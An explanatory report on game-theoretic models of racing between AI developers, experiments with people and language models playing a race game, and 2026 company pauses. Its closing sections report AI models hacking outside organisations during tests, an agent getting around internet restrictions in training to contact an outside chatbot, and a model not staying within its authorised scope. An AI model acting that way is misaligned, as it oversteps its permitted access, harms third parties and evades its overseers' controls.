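Suppose all the teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and e is 0.5. The leader sets its safety at 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, the leader has a 60% chance of success, which would be worth 0.5 to the second team, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety enough to overtake. In general,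 the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Closer races are therefore more dangerous. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2.

Teams might instead know only their own capability, or not even that. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
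| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding competing teams usually raises the risk. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of beating its rivals, but it bears the added danger only if it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams.

Knowing how capable they or their rivals are raises the risk, because teams can then tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. The order of the other two cases, knowing only one's own capability and knowing everyone's, can change when enmity between teams is low.

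However, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. For five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk in the table from 60% to 20%.

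The model does not represent time, and each team chooses only once, so no team can react if a rival slows down. The model can explain why a race might be unsafe, but it can't be used to estimate how much time developers would gain by avoiding one.

### What one more month costs a developer

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a timescale in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

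A catastrophe at any of the three developers would wipe out the value of all three. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe in a month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A year of accumulated safety knowledge cuts the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Waiting makes later models safer, but it also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous.

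A developer that survives has a business worth B and a chance p of winning a commercial prize Π. Its expected payoff is:

chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

T is the month in which a developer completes the takeoff period, and r is its monthly discount rate. Each month of head start multiplies the developer's odds of winning against a given rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

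Now suppose that all three are level and one of them considers waiting an extra month:

1. Discounting costs it r, which is 0.25% of its payoff.
2. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize is worth three times B, so this costs it another 2.5%.
3. The other two carry on as before, so the hazard falls by only a third of what it would if all three waited.

The month costs 2.75% of the payoff and brings a third of the possible safety gain. It is therefore worth waiting only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25%. Gan writes the general condition as:

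V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the hazard saved if every developer takes one more month.
- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%.
- κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize, here 0.075 a month.
- π is the prize's share of everything at stake for the industry, Π ÷ (Π + NB), here 0.5.

With these values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no developer falls behind by waiting and each gets the full reduction in hazard, so discounting is the only reason not to delay. The condition becomes V ≥ r, where r is 0.25%. A month's delay that would reduce the hazard by 3% is therefore well worth taking under a common rule, but no developer would take it alone.

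The gap between the two conditions has two causes. One is the contest for the prize, which accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. The other is the externality, since a developer ignores what its own caution does for its rivals' survival. Gan works out what would happen without each:

| Case | Hazard saving needed to accept a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
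|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each developer counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but the externality remains | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for the arrival date.)

In the model, a research share of 0.06% in month 69 is still more computing power than a developer's entire original stock. This is because computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so by then each has about 2,900 times as much as it started with. The steady doubling is one of the less believable parts of the calculation. A company whose models had almost stopped improving might well stop buying chips at that rate, and the takeoff would then last even longer. A milder common rule, which could delay arrival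 by at most 12 months, would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### What would slow the race in Gan's model

Each developer hurries more when there are more developers, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard. The saving needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two developers to 10.6% with four, and the share of computing power they spend on capability research rises from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

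In these figures, the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may do less research as the field grows. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five.

The value of being first matters just as much. If a head start were half as decisive, the three developers would cut research to 8% and take about 29 months. A head start might be that much less decisive if customers could easily switch to a better model that arrived later.

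Restraint by a single developer does much less than a common rule. When one of the three lowers its research share to 0.06%, the others lower theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A joint promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement. At the common rule's pace, waiting another month would reduce the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% reduction that would lead a racing developer to wait, so each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

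A more surprising remedy is for every developer to publish all its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so the race would end. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would face the full danger its work added. Developers would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan presents this as an ideal case that real releases would not match. A developer that delayed publication would keep a head start until it published, and research kept private would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. The calculation also leaves out people who would misuse powerful models, so it is a poor argument for publishing everything today. It is more useful for showing that developers hurry because they can keep a lead.

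Safety audits do not remove that lead. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the race would become less dangerous, and developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

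Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it were 25% more productive and developers kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. In Gan's model, however, developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, the faster pace cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so the audits still help. The model can't show how well auditors would do their work.

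### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Several of the headline figures are inputs to the model. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are the AI Futures Project's judgements about a scenario, taken from a worked example in its *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to match. The model calculates the 69 months, but that result depends on all of these inputs.

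This makes the argument for the contest's large role partly circular. At a 50% research share, another month would cut hazard by 8.3%, and discounting and the externality can explain why developers would pass up a cut of at most 0.75%. The contest accounts for the rest only because the model includes no other explanation. If developers race because they misjudge the danger, the calculation would wrongly attribute their haste to the prize.

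Even with Gan's numbers, the contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the 6% under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard needs a safety gain three times as large to offset any advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

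A lower starting risk changes how much of the gap the contest explains. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a developer would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 1.7%, still about seven times the reduction a common rule requires. The common rule would lower the risk to 4% and, by Gan's formula, extend the takeoff to about 48 months. The contest would then explain 44% of the gap on average, less than the externality.

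The calculation does not work for risks below about 12%, because discounting and the externality alone would push developers past the assumed research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed, which Gan expects to be riskier, but they are a reason not to treat even 25% as an obvious minimum.

The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, delay would only add months of exposure, and developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Amodei's case for an extra year or two also depends on this assumption.

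Gan also leaves current sales out of the payoff. A developer that cut capability research would have more computing power to serve customers, but the model doesn't count what those customers would pay. Counting sales income might make restraint more attractive, or it might make it less attractive, since new models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

### When two developers can hold each other back

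In Gan's model, developers choose one speed and keep it, but real companies can respond to their rivals. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for a model of why such coordination is hard.

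Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), explains more clearly when it could succeed. In its model, two firms can each move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

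At any moment, before a disaster, a firm's profit is:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount the future at rate r.

Suppose that both begin exactly at the threshold. A stream of income that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1 ÷ (r − x), as long as r is larger than x. This is enough to compare two futures:

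1. If both pace, they advance at speed g along the threshold. Profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk, so each firm's income is worth 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)].
2. If both race, they advance at speed 1 and profits grow at α − β until a disaster. A constant hazard h has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the income is worth 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + h].
3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + h, which simplifies to h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

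The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together. Since the real hazard may rise as the race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant value of h that would make racing worth the same as it is under the real hazard.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and h is 0.9. The firms give up 0.5 in profit growth by pacing but avoid a hazard of 0.9, so pacing should be better for both. Pacing is worth 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.34.

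This shows what both firms would prefer, but not what each would do. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. They first consider plans that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold currently stand:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
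| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower cut-off is also the point where the firms begin to prefer pacing. A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not accept a future worth less.

The upper cut-off is higher because a developer gives up more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both slow, each loses some growth from its own progress but is harmed less by its rival's. When only one slows, its rival's progress harms it as much as before, so it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. In the example, this loss is 1, which is more than the hazard of 0.9 that it would avoid by slowing.

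The example is therefore in the middle range, and the firms can get stuck in a race that both would like to leave. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and then starts racing again, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout.

In the middle range, each developer mainly needs assurance that the other will slow down too, and with it would keep to the slower pace without a fine. This is more hopeful than the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where assurance would not have been enough. Hassabis and Amodei spoke as though they were in the middle range, but an executive's public answer is weak evidence of what a company would do with a rival close behind.

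In the low range, both firms prefer the race, so assurance would not help. The public might still be much worse off, because the firms count only their own lost profits. A rule would have to change what the firms gain from racing, and they might oppose it together.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance in step with safety. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and would not remove the risk in the meantime. Developers who want to use this kind of mutual restraint should therefore start before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

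### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Mutual restraint works only if each firm can see when the other breaks it. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of length L to their model. Until the lag passes, a rival cannot see a firm's progress, and that progress brings neither profit nor danger. If full speed is 1 and the restrained pace is g, a firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) over a rival that is still holding back. The rival never closes this gap, even if it then races at full speed.

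In the numerical example, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. The formulas imply that pacing can last only if the lag is at most about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, this limit falls to 0.09. Both firms still prefer pacing, but by a smaller margin, so even a brief secret lead is tempting. If the lag exceeds the limit, they face a true prisoner's dilemma.

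This gives some support to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who could reveal a burst of internal progress before release. They would shorten the lag only if they told rivals or a regulator what they found, rather than reporting confidentially to the developer's own board. Transparency would matter less at the extremes, because pacing fails below the lower cut-off even with no lag, and at or above the upper one it can last however long the lag is.

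In the earlier model in *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops can never restart. Development creates the danger, so the risk ends once both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where further progress would no longer raise a firm's profits faster than it adds hazard, even if its rival stood still. But when firms don't see this immediately, a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices. If noticing takes long enough, both firms may race forever, and a disaster is then certain.

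Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. With very little trust that the rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In a real race, a chief executive's reputation for being determined to build superintelligence no matter what could therefore make cautious companies hurry.

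In the same model, better monitoring can backfire, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and only even faster detection restores it, so partial transparency could be worse than very little.

These results seem to conflict with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowledge of rivals never makes the race safer than complete ignorance, but the two models cover different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of how capable a rival is, in a contest where nobody can respond to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider whether a firm can see that its rival has slowed down or sped up, and then react. A monitoring scheme for real developers would probably reveal both a rival's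 capability and its changes of pace. It would do more good if it could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing to its rivals exactly how close they were.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

The models so far are mostly about how fast firms move. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

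If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms together spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Gan reaches the same conclusion about competition, but for a different reason. In Gan's model each additional developer brings its own computing power, whereas here the industry has the same total resources but uses them less safely.

When the number of competing firms is below a critical level, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above that level firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so it might as well compete and hope to win.

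A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. Whichever firm wins, there is a 50% chance that the system is safe and the winner gains 10 units, and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which both lose 20. The winner therefore expects to lose 5 units. A firm that drops out while its rival continues expects to lose 10, but one that stays in with an even chance of winning expects to lose 7.5. Both would be better off if neither built the system, but neither gains by dropping out alone.

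This could help explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and still invest heavily in AI. But a company that exaggerated the danger, or thought it could build AI more safely than its rivals, might do the same, so this behaviour does not confirm the model. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may support common rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

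Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show that limits on computing power or money can make AGI safer or riskier, depending on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources raise the risk. Limits on computing power therefore look more useful in a crowded industry than in one with two or three developers, though they would delay AGI in either.

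Both this model and Gan's suggest that merging developers could lower the risk by reducing the number of competitors, but it would not eliminate the risk. *Racing to Ruin* implies that even a firm with no serious rival keeps developing until the added hazard outweighs the added profit, and the firm's profit leaves out most of what the public would lose. A merger would also concentrate power and might raise prices, and these models include neither effect.

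Another possibility is a publicly funded developer that puts safety first. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that, in the model, such a developer could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This is somewhat counterintuitive, since it adds a competitor, and it works only if the public project resists the pressure to hurry.

### Where the models agree and where their assumptions decide the answer

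In all of these models, developers can race without being reckless or mistaken about the danger, as long as each gains from a lead and doesn't count all of the harm in its decisions. In most of them, a rule for everyone also works better than restraint by one company, though for different reasons. In Gan's model, a common rule prevents developers from speeding up while others hold back. In the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm needs the rule only as assurance that the other will slow down.

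Models differ on whether greater danger slows a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard makes permanent racing unprofitable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simple game that it also uses in an experiment. If players must either always play safe or always play unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52%, both are stable from there to 92%, and only safe play is stable above that.

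Tan reaches a much bleaker result about the race between the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. In that paper, ruin hits both sides equally whoever causes it, so the risk of ruin does not affect when either side decides to move, and greater danger does not slow them. Greater danger gives a competitor more reason to wait if holding back makes the disaster less likely, but not if its rival would run the same risk regardless, as in the invented AGI example.

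The models also differ on how rivals respond to one company's restraint. In Gan's model, developers slow somewhat when one of them cuts its research drastically, but barely respond to a small cut at the baseline. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so, and that this can leave everyone better off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same slowdown can lead to lasting restraint or just give away the lead, depending on what the rival expects. A company considering a pause on its own would therefore need to know how its rivals think, as well as how dangerous its model is.

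Customers cannot punish an unsafe developer in any of these models, though Zuckerberg relies on them to do so. They can in Tsoy's model, but it has no reward for being first. A model with both features might produce a slower race, particularly if buyers could see the risks and cared about them.

The most useful number still to be estimated is probably the value of a head start. A month's lead could be worth a great deal if customers stay with the first developer to reach a new level of capability, or if that developer's AI speeds up its own research. It is worth much less if rivals can copy the advance within weeks and customers switch easily. Gan had to infer this value from an assumed research share. Economists could try to estimate it from how sales and market shares change after each major release, though past releases may be a poor guide to a system that could replace most of the people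 who build it.

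## What people and companies have done when speed and safety conflicted

Formal models can show why a developer might hurry, but not whether people in that position do. In 2026 researchers published two experiments on this question, one with paid volunteers acting as companies and one with language models. Evidence about real developers is more relevant but harder to interpret, because most of it comes from the companies themselves.

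### A race game played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more within the round. Each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

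The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that it would end, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

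These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright but runs a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The data did not support their prediction that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The data also did not support their prediction that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would affect how they played.

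| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe for nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

People played Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10%. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The differences between the risk levels are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to a large change in risk.

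The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han examined this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed. In the kind of regression they had planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller. It would raise a 50% chance only to about 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

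The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. If they had just chosen Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead chose it slightly more often, if anything. Players who were behind also had a reason to gamble that real companies may not have, because a loser in this game could not suffer a setback.

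### The same game played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave the game to seven language models and compared them with the human players, using 60 records of play per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

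OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but it often played differently from people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players.

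Some models responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% of the time at the highest. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed.

When the instructions described a model's imaginary executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

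Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, whereas most of the formal models predict that danger increases steadily as competitors are added. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is not a clean test of that prediction.

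The models also may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a small model from outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. A model's choice of Safe is therefore not good evidence that it has weighed speed against danger.

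### What the games can show about companies

The human experiment gives some support to the idea that unsafe conduct spreads by imitation. People with the same instructions and stakes appeared to behave differently depending on what their rival had just done. If developers respond the same way, one company's shortcut could lead another to take one, even if neither has become more tolerant of risk. Evidence of a rival's restraint might also encourage restraint.

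However, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a company would cut safety. The bonus for the whole session was at most £5. Each player decided alone, without employees who might object, and customers, courts and regulators played no part. Players could not negotiate, and they were told their exact risk, which no developer can know.

The experiment's most important omission is probably harm to others. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results cannot show whether people would put the public at risk to win. Some might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2 prize, while others might be less careful because they would not bear the loss.

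The results for language models are a poor guide to what executives would do, so they matter mainly if companies let AI agents make such decisions. In that case, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could affect safety more than the size of the risk does.

### Decisions that favoured speed

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangers. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Eight people familiar with the process said that by 2025 testers sometimes had only days, which they blamed on pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

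Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can run in hours, and a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, and a test lasting a few days would miss problems that take people that long to find.

Four days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. A new clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

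The clause resembles the strategy of players who start with Safe and then copy their rival, but its conditions make it less automatic. It also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. The clause permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard because of a rival, but does not show that it has ever done so.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge is clearer evidence, because the company gave competition as a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

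A company that had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did later decided it no longer wanted to be bound by that promise. This is close to what the formal models predict.

None of these three decisions was a response to an accident. The companies published the two policy changes, so anyone can check them. The report on testing relied on anonymous sources, although OpenAI agreed that it had shortened the process. The policy changes affect what each company might do in future, but they do not show how much less safety work it has done since.

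### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

The largest group of pauses came in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A series of pauses at OpenAI followed.

Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

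Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July, KTVU reports. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups.

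In late September, OpenAI began its broadest pause, stopping other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

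A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised concerns before the decision. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Meta delayed its Muse model, which Zuckerberg attributed to safety and security work. KTVU reports that on 5 August Muse hacked another company during a test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. Public accounts do not establish whether the delay began before or after the hack, which makes this case harder to classify.

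Anthropic gave a different reason for its delay of 30 November. It had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, according to a passage of Dario Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It therefore moved pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, from November to January. Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

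Anthropic said it would use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the reassigned engineers came mostly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, and that some senior technical leaders are due to follow. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether major new training methods would make a model harder to monitor. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

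### How far incidents explain the restraint

Most of these pauses followed an incident at the company that paused. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models under test took actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers if it happens again, so pausing can be in its commercial interest.

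Several of the formal models predict less racing when developers face more danger themselves, and a pause after an incident is consistent with that prediction. Such a pause is weaker evidence about whether a company would give up profit to protect the public when its own business seemed safe.

However, incidents did not always lead to a visible pause. According to KTVU, Google reported on 18 September, and only after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, also during tests. On 30 September, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first.

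The clearest cases without an incident are both Anthropic's: the November delay and one from before ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed releasing its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the new technology's safety properties. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March.

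Even the November delay came after four months of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei's statement rules out a particular incident as the trigger, but the earlier incidents could still have influenced the company's new standard or made its customers and employees more willing to accept a delay.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published a figure for how much its September pause hurt it competitively. The company was behind its internal revenue targets in November. The shelved model, stronger competition, or overly ambitious targets may have contributed, but no public evidence separates their effects.

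Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances have forced its decision. Neither estimates the lost revenue.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, WPXI reports. This suggests that investors do not always punish a company for slowing down, but one day's price change is weak evidence. Anthropic announced the delay together with a plan for legislation that might help a company already in the lead, and investors may have been responding to that. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, according to UA.News. Investors might also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had little fear of being overtaken.

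Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and it is large compared with the gap between leading US developers. It is much smaller compared with the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at the new speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old speed.

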